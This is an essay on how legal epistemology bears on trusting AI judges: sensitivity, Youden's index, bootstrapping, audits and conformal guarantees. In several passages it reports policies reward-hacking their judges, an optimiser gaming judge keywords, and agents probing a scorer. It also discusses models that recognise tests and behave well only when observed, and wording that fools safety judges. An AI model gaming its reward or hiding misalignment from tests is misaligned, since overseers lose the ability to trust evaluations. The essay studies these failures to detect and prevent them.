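Someone who thinks in terms of expected value can ignore the dispute about justification. Suppose that accepting a correct answer gains a company B, accepting a wrong one costs it C, and rejecting an answer gains and costs nothing. If p is the probability that the answer is correct, the company should accept it when

pB > (1 − p)C, or equivalently p > C / (B + C)

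If a wrong answer loses the company nine times as much as a correct one gains, the company should rely on an answer only when the probability that it is correct is above 90%. This threshold doesn't depend on whether anyone knows that the answer is correct.

The same reasoning shows when to keep inquiring. If the company would otherwise accept the answer, an expert check that always finds the truth is worth buying when it costs less than (1 − p)C, the expected cost of an error. With p at 95% and C at $1,000, the check is worth buying for anything under $50. This may explain part of the appeal of the knowledge norm, since a court case has high stakes and looking for a witness often takes little effort. It doesn't explain why, when neither side can find any more evidence, a court would accept a witness who is right 70% of the time but refuse a 70% market share.

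Good odds are enough to estimate an average. An insurer that expects 1,000 bus accidents can budget for about 700 by Blue Buses without knowing who caused any of them. Similarly, a team that wants a policy's pass rate on 1,000 proofs doesn't need to know whether any particular proof is valid. If it knows how often the judge accepts valid and invalid proofs of that kind, it can correct the judge's total.

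It is hard to find p for a single verdict, because a judge's test score may not apply to the answer the engineer is now considering. She can use expected-value reasoning to decide what to do once she has the right odds, but not to check whether the odds she got from the test are right.

### Decisions that people can contest

A model's reliability may justify believing its verdict without justifying what people do to someone because of that verdict. Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, accept that reliability can justify the belief. They use an example from the philosopher Richard Feldman, in which an expert birdwatcher and a novice both correctly identify a bird as a pink-spotted flycatcher. The novice is guessing, so only the expert is justified, although she couldn't explain exactly how she recognised the bird. Smart and colleagues think a well-trained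 model can be like the expert.

But they argue that a decision with serious consequences for someone needs moral justification too. The person must be able to contest the decision, and someone must be accountable for it. COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely prisoners are to reoffend, meets neither condition by itself. A prisoner with a high score can't tell the program about extenuating circumstances. The program may reflect how often people in a large group were rearrested, but it can't explain why this prisoner would be. The researchers therefore recommend using such models within human procedures that include ways to challenge their outputs.

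These requirements matter, but they don't demand knowledge. A court could hear every appeal and still get many wrong, and a model could be a source of knowledge even if nobody had a right to appeal. The requirements also apply to some AI judges much more than others. If an AI judge fails a student's essay, the student should have a way to challenge the grade. But when a judge compares two versions of a policy that a company is still developing, usually nobody has a similar complaint.

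A language model can at least consider a new argument, which COMPAS can't. But an appeal to the same model may reward persuasiveness more than merit. In the debate experiments at Google DeepMind, the judge tended to favour longer arguments until the researchers limited the length of arguments.

### Knowledge fetishism

Enoch and colleagues think sensitivity explains why market share seems to be worse evidence than a witness. If another company's bus had caused the accident, the witness would probably have said so, and the court would not have blamed the Blue Bus Company. But Blue Bus would still have owned 70% of the buses, so a court relying on market share would have blamed it anyway. Or suppose that only ten of the 1,000 people at a stadium event bought tickets, and a court convicts John of gatecrashing merely because he was there. The conviction is probably correct, but the court would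 also have convicted him if he had bought a ticket.

They also point out that people react differently when the two kinds of evidence mislead. A court that relies on market share knows it will be wrong about 30% of the time, so its mistakes need no further explanation. When a witness is mistaken, we ask what went wrong, such as whether the light was bad. Similarly, when an AI judge that examines each solution makes a mistake, its developers can look for the cause and perhaps fix it. If the judge instead relies on the track record of the solution's author, they can only say that the author is wrong 5% of the time.

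After giving this explanation, Enoch and colleagues deny that courts should care about it. They ask readers to choose between two criminal court systems for their children to live under. System A is better by the standards of epistemology, perhaps because it convicts only on sensitive evidence, but System B convicts fewer innocent people. They call choosing A a kind of fetishism, because it means accepting more wrongful convictions for the sake of an epistemological virtue.

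In *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, Enoch, Fisher and Spectre extend the charge to any system that gives up accuracy just to gain knowledge, justification or some similar status. The philosopher Sarah Moss objects that whatever a person knows is true, so a court that convicted only when it knew the defendant was guilty would never convict an innocent person. Enoch, Fisher and Spectre reply that a legal system can only tell people to try to convict on knowledge, and people who try may fail. Acquitting more guilty people also does harm, since some of them will commit further crimes.

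The example of the two systems assumes that we know which one is more accurate. In practice, people have to judge this from past performance, and System B's advantage may depend on circumstances that will change. A developer choosing between two AI judges may therefore reasonably prefer the one that responds to the quality of the answers, even if it scored slightly lower in a test, because she expects it to be more accurate on new answers. She still wants fewer errors, so her preference isn't fetishism.

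Enoch and colleagues also allow that people within a system may reason differently from the people who design it. In a comparison they borrow from the philosopher John Rawls, those who write the rules of baseball may think about the crowd's enjoyment, but an umpire should call balls and strikes as she sees them. Similarly, "Don't know? Don't convict!" could be a good rule for a juror even if the designers of the court system care only about getting more cases right. A company could likewise tell its reviewers to release only what they know to be sound, if the rule prevented enough errors to justify the delay.

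### The incentive to obey the law

Enoch and colleagues reject knowledge as a goal for courts, but they still find a reason to distrust statistical evidence such as market shares and attendance figures. Suppose John is standing at the stadium gates and knows the court will convict him because 98% of the people inside are gatecrashers. Buying a ticket will make almost no difference to his chance of punishment, so the law gives him almost no reason to buy one. He would have a much better reason if the court relied on a witness or a video, because that evidence depends on what he does.

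The argument adapts the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico's explanation of why courts restrict evidence about a defendant's character. A person's character and past are already fixed when they decide whether to commit a crime. If these largely determined the verdict, obeying the law would have little effect on it.

This gives sensitivity a practical value. At the gates, the law deters John only if he can think, "If I buy a ticket, they won't punish me." At a later trial, the corresponding statement is that the court would not have punished him if he had bought a ticket, which is also the condition for the verdict to be sensitive. So there is reason to want sensitive verdicts from a legal system even if knowledge has no legal value.

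How much this matters depends on the case. Chiao questions how much statistical evidence weakens deterrence, and how much deterrence contributes to good behaviour. Many people don't know how courts use evidence, and most refrain from assault for moral reasons. In *Sense and "Sensitivity"*, Enoch and Fisher themselves propose that the rules for admitting statistics should depend on the type of offence.

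Hawthorne, Isaacs and Sridharan (2021), in *Statistical evidence and incentives in the law*, argue that this account of incentives is wrong in important ways. They think incentives give a much better case for relying on statistics in toxic torts, which are lawsuits over harm from dangerous substances. An invented example suggests why. Suppose a factory's pollution raises the number of cancer cases in a town from 100 to 160, and nobody can tell which patients the factory harmed. If courts refused to rely on the statistics, the factory might never pay for any of the 60 extra cases and would have less reason to stop polluting. Unlike John, who can barely affect the attendance figure, the factory can lower the number of cancer cases by polluting less.

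### Would safety serve the law better?

The legal scholar Michael Pardo argues that courts should care about safety instead. In one of his examples, a man is charged with possessing at least 500 grams of a drug. A chemist correctly testifies that he had more than a kilogram, but her method overestimates weights by up to a gram. If he had possessed just under 500 grams, she might have reported more than 500. Pardo concludes that her testimony is insensitive but perfectly good.

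Enoch and Spectre reply in *Sensitivity, Safety, and the Law* that the closest possible world need not be the one with the nearest weight. If the drug comes in 200-gram packets, the man would more easily have had 400 grams than 499, and the chemist would have got that right. Similarly, when we test an AI judge, the smallest edit that would make a proof invalid may be a mistake the policy would never make, so the judge's failure to notice it may matter little.

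Pardo also argues that safety explains the Blue Bus case. He imagines ten accidents caused by the Red Bus Company. Relying on market share would wrongly blame the Blue Bus Company all ten times, while relying on the witness would do so only three times. Enoch and Spectre object that this looks more like an argument for sensitivity, since it considers only cases where the claim against the Blue Bus Company is false. In ten accidents caused by Blue Buses, market share would be right every time and the witness only seven times. The following comparison combines both sets of accidents and assumes that the witness is equally good at recognising both companies' buses.

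| Evidence | Blames Blue when Blue is responsible | Blames Blue when Red is responsible | Correct in 7 Blue and 3 Red accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market share | 100% | 100% | 7 out of 10 |
| Witness | 70% | 30% | 7 out of 10 |

The witness and the market share are equally accurate overall, but only the witness's evidence changes with the facts of the case. Youden's index, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, is 0.4 for the witness and zero for the market share.

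Enoch and Spectre point out that safety doesn't reliably capture this difference. If the Red Bus Company had much stricter safety rules, an accident involving one of its buses might be a remote possibility. A belief based on market share could then be safe, but the market-share evidence would seem just as suspicious. They also describe a fact-finder who is dogmatically convinced that the defendant is guilty. His verdict is safe if the defendant could not easily have been innocent, but his method is still flawed. The judge that accepts every two-digit sum has the same fault.

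Chiao would replace both conditions with error rates over many cases. He considers a prison yard where 99 of 100 prisoners attacked a guard. The rule "everyone in the yard is guilty" can't pick out the innocent prisoner. But if the police had also suspected 9,900 other people in the town, all of them innocent, the same rule would clear 9,900 of the 9,901 innocent people. How well evidence separates the guilty from the innocent therefore depends on who was under suspicion.

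The same thing can happen when researchers test an AI judge. If a test mixes answers from a strong and a weak model, a judge that accepts everything from the strong one will look discerning, even though it can't tell that model's good answers from its bad ones. This matters most in training, where the judge has to compare different answers from the same policy.

### A reward that would be the same for a bad output

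The incentive argument about courts also seems to apply to AI training, although this extension is an inference. Suppose a policy earns a reward of 1 when the judge accepts its output and 0 otherwise. Its average reward is the true positive rate for a good output and the false positive rate for a bad one. The difference between these rates, Youden's index, is the average gain from producing a good output instead of a bad one. When the index is zero, the reward does not favor good outputs, even if nearly every verdict is correct.

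Suppose that 98% of a policy's answers are good. A judge that accepts everything is right 98% of the time, but it gives good and bad answers the same reward. A second judge accepts 90% of the good answers and 20% of the bad ones. It is right only about 90% of the time, but a good answer earns 0.7 more reward on average than a bad one. Someone who chose by accuracy alone would pick the first judge, even though the policy can't learn anything from its verdicts.

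In the training method that Lyu and colleagues used, a response earns credit only if its reward is above its group's average. If the judge accepts every response, its verdicts give none of them an advantage, so any other part of the reward determines which ones earn credit. If the developer subtracts a small penalty for length, the policy will then learn to write shorter answers whether or not they are correct.

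Accuracy and incentives can conflict when a judge is told who wrote each solution. An author's track record can make the judge's verdicts more accurate, especially when the solution alone doesn't provide enough evidence to decide. Using the record may be sensible in a report on a finished model. In training, it acts like evidence about a defendant's character, because it stays the same whatever the policy writes next. The more the judge relies on it, the less the reward depends on the new solution, so a developer would usually do better to hide the author's identity during training.

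Unlike John, a policy in training doesn't need to know how the judge works or think about the consequences, because training makes highly rewarded kinds of output more common regardless. Chiao's point that many people don't know how courts use evidence therefore has less force here. His other point, that people may behave well for reasons other than punishment, has a closer parallel, since a policy may already do good work because of its earlier training. A constant reward wouldn't by itself undo that, but it wouldn't lead to any improvement either.

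Strict sensitivity isn't quite what training requires, because it concerns only the closest world in which the output is bad, while training depends on how the judge handles all the bad outputs the policy might actually write. The judge that notices missing brackets but not faulty loops can give sensitive verdicts, but its rewards would teach the policy to close its brackets without teaching it to fix its loops.

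### Models that recognise tests

John would behave differently if he knew which gates had cameras. An AI model might likewise behave well only when it detects a test. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face evidently had some idea that they were being evaluated, since they tried to learn how the scorer worked.

Suppose a company wants to know whether a model is misaligned, meaning that it has aims its developers didn't intend and would act on them in real use. The company gives the model a chance to cause harm in a simulated office, and an AI judge correctly reports that the model did nothing harmful. The company concludes that the model isn't misaligned. This conclusion is insensitive if a misaligned model would have recognised the simulation and behaved just as well. The judge made no mistake, because its verdict was only about what happened in the test.

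The conclusion could still be safe if the company's training methods hardly ever produce misaligned models, but the test would then have added nothing to that safety.

Sensitivity gives a yes-or-no answer, while Bayes' theorem shows how much a pass is worth. In terms of odds, it says that

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)

where the odds are those of the model's being aligned rather than misaligned. The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If it is 1, a pass is equally likely either way and is no evidence at all.

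Suppose, using invented figures, that the model has a 10% chance of being misaligned, so the odds are 9 to 1 that it is aligned. An aligned model passes 95% of the time, sometimes failing through clumsiness. A misaligned model passes 5% of the time if it doesn't recognise the test, but 95% of the time if it does. The table shows how a pass becomes weaker evidence of alignment as a misaligned model becomes more likely to recognise the test.

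| Chance that a misaligned model recognises the test | Chance that it passes | Likelihood ratio | Chance of misalignment after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 19 | 0.6% |
| 20% | 23% | 4.1 | 2.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 1.9 | 5.5% |
| 80% | 77% | 1.2 | 8.3% |
| 100% | 95% | 1 | 10% |

Even a 20% chance of recognition removes most of the value of a pass. With an 80% chance, the company has learned very little.

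More tests help only if the model's chances of recognising them are fairly independent. If a misaligned model has a separate 50% chance of recognising each of ten tests, ten passes have a likelihood ratio of more than 600. Suppose instead that it has a 50% chance of recognising all the tests, perhaps because every simulated office is unnaturally neat, and otherwise recognises none. Ten passes then have a likelihood ratio of only about 2, and further passes cannot raise it above 2.

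A failure can still be strong evidence. Suppose a misaligned model recognises a single test half the time and fails when it doesn't, while an aligned model fails 5% of the time. If the chance of misalignment starts at 10%, one failure raises it to about 53%, while one pass lowers it only to 5.5%.

For this calculation, the company needs to estimate how often a misaligned model would both recognise the test and change its behaviour, which is hard to do without a misaligned model to study. Measuring how often models recognise tests doesn't directly supply that estimate. An aligned model may recognise every test and behave no differently, so a high recognition rate doesn't show that a model is hiding anything. A low rate isn't fully reassuring if researchers measured it by asking the model, because a misaligned model could have a reason to deny noticing the test.

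## How can a judge's trustworthiness be tested?

To test a judge, we need something to compare its verdicts with. If we check them only against the judge's own judgments, they will all look correct. That test is obviously worthless, but philosophers have found it hard to explain why.

### Bootstrapping

The philosopher Jonathan Vogel describes Roxanne, whose car has a very reliable fuel gauge. She believes whatever it shows, though she has no idea whether it is reliable. To find out, she reads the gauge, which shows "full", and so believes that the tank is full. She concludes that the gauge was right this time. After many such checks, the gauge has a perfect record, and she infers that it is reliable.

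The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains why this is awkward for reliabilism. Roxanne's eyesight, gauge and inductive reasoning are all reliable. If reliable processes are enough for knowledge, she now knows that the gauge is reliable, although she never checked the tank. Philosophers call this bootstrapping.

Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, gives a similar example. A man who doesn't know whether his colour vision is reliable looks at some coloured cards. One looks red, so he concludes that it is red, and therefore that his eyes worked. Cohen points out that the man knew beforehand that every card would seem to confirm his eyesight, so the test can't confirm it. He might notice some faults, for instance if the colours kept changing, but someone who always saw red as green would pass.

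We could avoid bootstrapping by requiring people to know that a source is reliable before they can learn anything from it, but then it is hard to see how anyone could start learning. To know that our eyes are reliable, we would first have to know that some of what we see is true, and we can't know that without relying on our eyes or on some other source that needs the same check.

Sosa's answer uses his distinction between animal and reflective knowledge. People can have animal knowledge that a wall is red without knowing that their eyes are reliable. Reflective knowledge requires them to know that their eyes are reliable too, and Sosa thinks the two beliefs can support each other. He compares justification to a web attached to the world, in which each belief helps hold the others in place. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Reflective Knowledge*, people who have true beliefs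 about which sources are reliable can use those beliefs to decide what else to believe, and will tend to be right more often.

Crispin Wright (2011), in *Frictional coherentism?*, doubts that this solves the problem. We can't rationally be more confident that the wall is red than that the lighting is normal, because red light could make a white wall look red. If we start with no view about the lighting, and seeing the wall only slightly raises our confidence that it is normal, we still can't be confident that the wall is red. And if someone asked why we thought the lighting was normal, we could only point to how the wall looks. Wright allows that he may have misunderstood Sosa. Cohen and James Van Cleve object that the reasoning is the same as in bootstrapping, so Sosa still makes knowledge of reliability too easy.

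Wright proposes that a source can give us knowledge if we know or may rationally trust that it is reliable. He thinks we may trust some things without evidence because every inquiry takes something for granted. But the results of an inquiry can't then support what we had to trust at the start. Pritchard replies that Wright's argument seems to show only that such trust is practical, not that what we trust is likely to be true.

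This debate is mostly about sources such as sight and memory, which we can't check without using them. Roxanne has an easier problem because she could empty the tank and pour in a measured amount of fuel. According to Lyons, Sosa also distinguishes basic sources from those we must have reason to endorse before their results count as evidence. An AI judge, like the fuel gauge, seems to be the second kind. Its developers can compare its verdicts with an answer key, the result of running a program, or an expert's opinion. They still have to trust the expert, but the comparison could show them that the judge is wrong, which Roxanne can't discover by reading the gauge alone.

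### Judges that check other judges

Developers often test one judge against another because human labels are expensive. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) tested four judges, three of them Qwen models, on factual questions. One of their three ways of deciding whether an answer was correct was to have a Qwen2.5 model compare it with a reference answer. Using a reference answer is much better than asking another judge for its opinion. But if Qwen models tend to accept the same nearly correct answers, the test would count the judges' mistakes as correct verdicts.

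A very high rate of agreement between two judges can be a sign that they make the same errors. Suppose each judge returns the wrong verdict on 5% of outputs. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 9.5% of outputs. A developer who treats the second judge's verdicts as correct will think the first is 90.5% accurate, when it is really 95% accurate. If they share four-fifths of their errors, they disagree on only 2% of outputs, and the first judge looks 98% accurate.

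Some evidence suggests that judges share errors. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Rao and Callison-Burch, who found that language-model judges make errors on the same items as decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed list of options. Training can make this worse. Liu and colleagues' policy learned to deceive both the judge that trained it and the gold-standard judge.

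### Changing one thing at a time

A tester can check whether a judge responds to correctness by putting one error in a correct output and having the judge evaluate each version separately. A judge that accepts both has missed the error. This comes close to testing for sensitivity, because it shows whether the judge would have accepted the output if it had been wrong.

Suppose a tester makes 100 such pairs from valid proofs and gets these results:

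- The judge accepts both versions of 60 proofs.
- It accepts only the valid version of 35.
- It rejects both versions of 4.
- It accepts only the invalid version of 1.

The judge's true positive rate is 95% and its false positive rate is 61%, so Youden's index is only 0.34. If 95% of the proofs in an ordinary test were valid, the same judge would be right about 92% of the time, and few people would suspect a problem.

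The errors should be ones the policy could easily make. A good way to get them is to collect the policy's own wrong outputs and have an expert correct each one with as few changes as possible. Even then, the judge might respond to signs of editing, such as a sudden change in notation, instead of to the error. The tester can check for this by making harmless edits of about the same size.

A tester can also check whether a judge depends on irrelevant features by making harmless changes, such as altering the layout, adding an apology, or swapping the order of two answers. Similarly, Saeed and colleagues rotate the list of options given to their smaller model and treat a change in its answer as a warning that it may be wrong.

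One way to test a judge is to change a feature of an output that doesn't affect its correctness and see whether the verdict changes. If it does, the judge depends on something it should ignore, but an unchanged verdict shows only that this feature made no difference for these outputs. A judge that accepts everything would pass every test of this kind, so testers also need to change whether the output is correct.

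The earlier example of algebra solutions shows why it helps to do both. Nearly all the correct solutions had numbered steps, and nearly all the wrong ones were in loose paragraphs. The table gives invented acceptance rates for three judges on all four combinations of correctness and format.

| Solution | Layout judge | Algebra judge | Mixed judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, numbered steps | 95% | 95% | 95% |
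| Correct, loose paragraphs | 5% | 95% | 85% |
| Wrong, numbered steps | 95% | 5% | 40% |
| Wrong, loose paragraphs | 5% | 5% | 5% |

All three judges would score 95% on a test that used only the top and bottom rows. The middle rows show that one responds only to layout, another only to algebra, and the third to both.

Testers can also use a program to search for wording that fools a judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites a study of 15 attack methods in which such searches could make judges call every harmful output safe. This shows that a judge can be fooled, but not how likely such wording is to appear in use.

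### Fresh labels from the setting of use

To learn how often a judge is wrong in use, developers need human labels for a random sample of the outputs it grades. The sample should include both outputs the judge accepted and outputs it rejected. If the judge does worse on this sample than it did in the original test, by more than chance would explain, the inputs have probably changed. Labelling both samples by the same rules helps rule out a change in labelling as the cause.

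Human labels contain mistakes too. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, outside labellers had to pass a ten-example quiz before starting. The researchers later reviewed 90 of their assignments and agreed with 95% of the decisions about whether an answer was harmful. If about 5% of labels are wrong, even a perfect judge will appear to make mistakes. An expert can recheck the cases where judge and labeller disagree, but should also recheck some where they agree, because both could be wrong.

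### How many checks are enough?

Suppose an expert checks 300 randomly chosen verdicts and finds no errors. If the judge were wrong 1% of the time, the probability of this result would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

With 95% confidence, the expert can therefore say only that the error rate is no higher than about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after n checks without an error is 3/n. One error in the 300 checks would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

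A limit of 1% may be good enough for a report but not for training. One small training run in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues produced 76,800 responses, so a 1% error rate would allow 768 wrong verdicts. In their main runs, the policies collected between 234 and 804 rewards for a kind of empty answer before the researchers counted it as exploited. A judge could therefore pass the 300 checks and still make enough errors to start reward hacking, if most of those errors rewarded the same kind of answer. To limit the errors to 234 in the small run, the expert would have to find no errors in about 980 checks.

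All this assumes that the judge's error rate stays the same, but training can raise it. Exposure combines how often the policy writes each kind of bad answer with how often the judge accepts it, so measuring it before training gives some warning. Lyu and colleagues measured how often the policy writes each kind using 4,000 responses, about 5% as many as in a full run. If a kind of answer never appears in 4,000 responses, its true share is probably below 0.075%, or about 0.2 responses in each training step of 256. The lowest exposure that led to exploitation in their main runs was almost ten times as high.

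So 4,000 responses were plenty for that experiment. But developers can measure exposure only for the kinds of answer they think to look for, and exposure predicts which flaw a policy will exploit first, but not what the policy will do later. Developers therefore also need to check outputs during training.

### Auditing during training

Wahi describes an optimiser that found, without being directed to them, certain keywords that a judge favoured. The score rose from 23.1% to 80.0% because the outputs imitated the judge's preferred wording, not because they became more precise. No one could have distinguished this from real progress by the scores alone, but they would have had a much better chance after reading a few of the accepted outputs.

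An audit during training should include a random sample of accepted outputs, because training will make outputs like these more common. An audit that checks only the judge's least confident verdicts could miss an exploit every time, since an exploit can earn a top score.

Suppose an expert reads 30 accepted outputs at regular intervals. The chance of finding at least one exploit depends on how common they have become:

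| Exploits among accepted outputs | Chance that 30 checks include one |
|---|---|
| 1% | 26% |
| 5% | 79% |
| 20% | over 99% |

Small, frequent audits are therefore unlikely to catch an exploit when it first appears, but they should catch it before it becomes dominant, unless it spreads very quickly between audits. They also depend on the expert recognising the exploit, so reading more proofs may not help if the policy has learned to write ones that fool experts too.

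When some tasks have answer keys, a program can do much of this work. Lyu and colleagues had their policy answer 100 problems twice at every tenth step, and used a program with the correct answers to count the wrong answers that the judge accepted. The program did not affect the rewards. The researchers also checked 200 responses by hand and found that the program was right on 195 of them. Audit problems need to be as hard as the training problems, because exploitation happened only on hard problems in these experiments.

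Developers should also avoid using the audit as another reward. If they train the policy on the auditors' verdicts, the policy may learn to exploit the auditors' mistakes as well, and the developers will lose their independent check.

### Correcting an average

If developers know how often a judge accepts good and bad outputs, they can correct its average without finding out which verdicts are wrong. Epidemiologists use the same method, called the Rogan-Gladen correction, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Let g be the true share of good outputs. The judge accepts some of the good outputs and some of the bad ones, so

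pass rate = TPR × g + FPR × (1 − g)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Solving for g gives

g = (pass rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose a judge passes 60% of a policy's outputs, with a true positive rate of 95%. It correctly rejects 90% of bad outputs, which is called its true negative rate, so its false positive rate is 10%. The corrected figure is

(0.60 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10) ≈ 59%

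This is close to the raw pass rate. But if the true negative rate has slipped to 70%, the same pass rate implies

(0.60 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) ≈ 46%

A developer who kept using the old rates would report 59% and be wrong by about 13 percentage points. During training, the pass rate could stay at 60% while the policy got considerably worse.

Even without a shift, errors in the estimated rates make the correction inaccurate. If the 90% true negative rate was estimated from 100 bad outputs, the real rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 82% to 95%. That uncertainty alone would put the share of good outputs between about 55% and 61%. The correction divides by Youden's index, which is near zero when a judge can barely tell good outputs from bad ones, so a small error in either rate then produces a large error in the result.

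*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction for harmfulness judges. The researchers multiply the share of answers a judge flags as harmful by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged answers that really are harmful. Developers can estimate precision by labelling only the flagged answers. The correction removes false alarms from the total but doesn't add the harmful answers the judge missed.

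### Judges that abstain

Developers who need to rely on individual verdicts can let the judge abstain on difficult cases. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a method for doing this with judges that compare two answers. It provides a statistical guarantee about how often people would agree with the verdicts the judges do give.

The method needs a measure of the judge's confidence. Asking a model how confident it is, or using the probability it assigns to its verdict, gave figures that were much too high. The researchers instead gave the model a few examples of one person's preferences and asked for a verdict, then repeated this with other people's examples. They treated the judge's confidence as low when the verdicts differed.

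They then used about 500 comparisons with human labels to decide how much confidence to require. They started with a very strict threshold and calculated an upper limit on how often people would disagree with the verdicts that passed it. If the limit was low enough, they tried a slightly looser threshold, and stopped when the limit became too high. For example, if people disagreed with 20 of the 200 verdicts above some threshold, the upper limit would be about 13% with 90% confidence. A developer who wanted at least 85% agreement would accept that threshold.

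To save money, the system had a cheap model judge each comparison first. If that model wasn't confident enough, a stronger one judged the comparison, and if none of the models was confident enough, the system abstained. On real conversations with chatbots, GPT-4 alone agreed with people about 78% of the time. With a target of 85% agreement, the new system gave verdicts on 63% of the comparisons and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random repetitions, above the guaranteed minimum of 90%. People also disagreed with each other more often about the comparisons it abstained on, which suggests that it was picking out hard cases.

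Later work adapted this idea to other tasks. *SCOPE* (2026) also aims to keep the error rate below a target when judges compare two answers. Badshah and colleagues' judge searches the web when it is unsure about a fact and abstains if it is still unsure. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) applies a guarantee to records of AI agents' actions. If a person needs six minutes to review each record, the method saves about 30 hours per thousand records on one set of tasks and 59 on another, while keeping the error rate on the automated part to at most 10%. On a third set, the judges told good work from bad so poorly that the method could not automate any reviews.

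A developer still has to decide how to handle the remaining cases. Badshah and colleagues marked them for human review but did not carry out the review, and *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) also leaves open how to design it. The remaining cases will often be the hardest, so reviewers may make more mistakes on them than on a random sample.

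### What the guarantee covers

Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, examined what such guarantees are worth when labels are scarce. The study used simple classifiers that predict whether a model's solution is correct, but the same statistics apply to AI judges. To certify an error rate of at most α with confidence 1 − δ, while trying G possible thresholds, a standard method needs at least

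log(G/δ) / −log(1 − α)

accepted cases without a single error. With a 10% error rate, 90% confidence and 20 thresholds, that is 51 cases. With a 5% error rate it is 104. If the judge accepts only a quarter of the labelled cases, the developer needs four times as many labels. For a single threshold, a 1% error rate and 95% confidence, the formula gives 299, which is where the 300 checks came from.

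When there are too few labels, the method usually abstains on everything. Balaji shows that this can make a guarantee misleading. A promise that the method will fail at most 10% of the time counts every refusal to certify as a success. If the method issues a certificate only 10% of the time, every certificate could be wrong without breaking the promise. In general,

P(certificate is wrong, given that the method issues one) ≤ δ / P(method issues one)

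In one simulation, the method issued a certificate in 0.4% of trials, and 69% of those certificates were wrong, though the true error rates were usually only slightly above the target. A developer who has a certificate wants to know how often issued certificates are wrong, rather than how often the method avoids issuing a wrong one across all trials.

The guarantee, like an ordinary test score, covers only cases from the same population as the labelled ones, because the calculation depends on the labelled cases being random draws from that population. Saeed and colleagues therefore state that no such guarantee is possible for unseen shifts in the population.

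A guarantee may still hold if the shift is mild. Jung and colleagues calibrated their system on answers from some chatbots and tested it on answers from others, and it still met its targets more than 90% of the time, though the conversations were of the same kind. Balaji calibrated classifiers on school mathematics and used them on other reasoning tasks. The classifiers exceeded the target error rate in 40 of 45 comparisons where the new task was harder than the target allowed for, and in none of the 27 where it was easier. The answers they accepted on the new tasks were typically hardly more accurate than the full set of answers.

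The choice of confidence measure matters too. Saeed and colleagues aimed for an error rate of at most 10% on shifted tasks. They missed this target in 3 to 5 of 27 tests when they used a confidence measure they had trained to predict errors, and in 5 to 15 when they used the model's highest probability. A 90% guarantee would allow two or three misses in 27 even without any shift.

Some methods account for particular changes. *CS-WCP* (2026) deals with uncertainty about the mix of known groups of cases, and *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* suggests watching for drift and recalibrating when it becomes too large. The guarantees in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) concern agreement with people, who may also be wrong, and the paper warns that they do not certify correctness.

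### What remains under optimisation

Grote and colleagues use the term "performativity" for shifts that a model's use causes. Optimising against a judge is a clear example.

Balaji tested this by generating 32 solutions to each problem and keeping the one that the classifier scored highest, using thresholds set on ordinary solutions. Four cases produced enough certificates to study. In three of them, the error rate among accepted solutions rose to between 1.12 and 1.52 times the target. In the fourth, where the selection had actually improved the solutions, the error rate stayed below the target.

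Balaji then recalibrated on solutions chosen in the same way, which made the guarantee valid again. But in three of the four main cases, the recalibrated method accepted at most 0.5% of solutions on average.

Recalibration is harder during training because the policy keeps changing. If a developer collected 500 new labels every 30 steps, a 300-step run would need 5,000 labels. Each guarantee would apply to the policy as it was when the developer collected the labels, and could be out of date a few steps later.

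Even a valid guarantee may not make single verdicts safe. A judge might meet its target with an error rate of 10% among accepted outputs, yet all of those errors could come from one exploit. If an error counts as close when its probability is above 5%, every acceptance would then be unsafe. Passing uncertain cases to people would not catch the exploit if the judge were confident in those verdicts. To find it, people would also have to read a random sample of the outputs that the judge was sure about.
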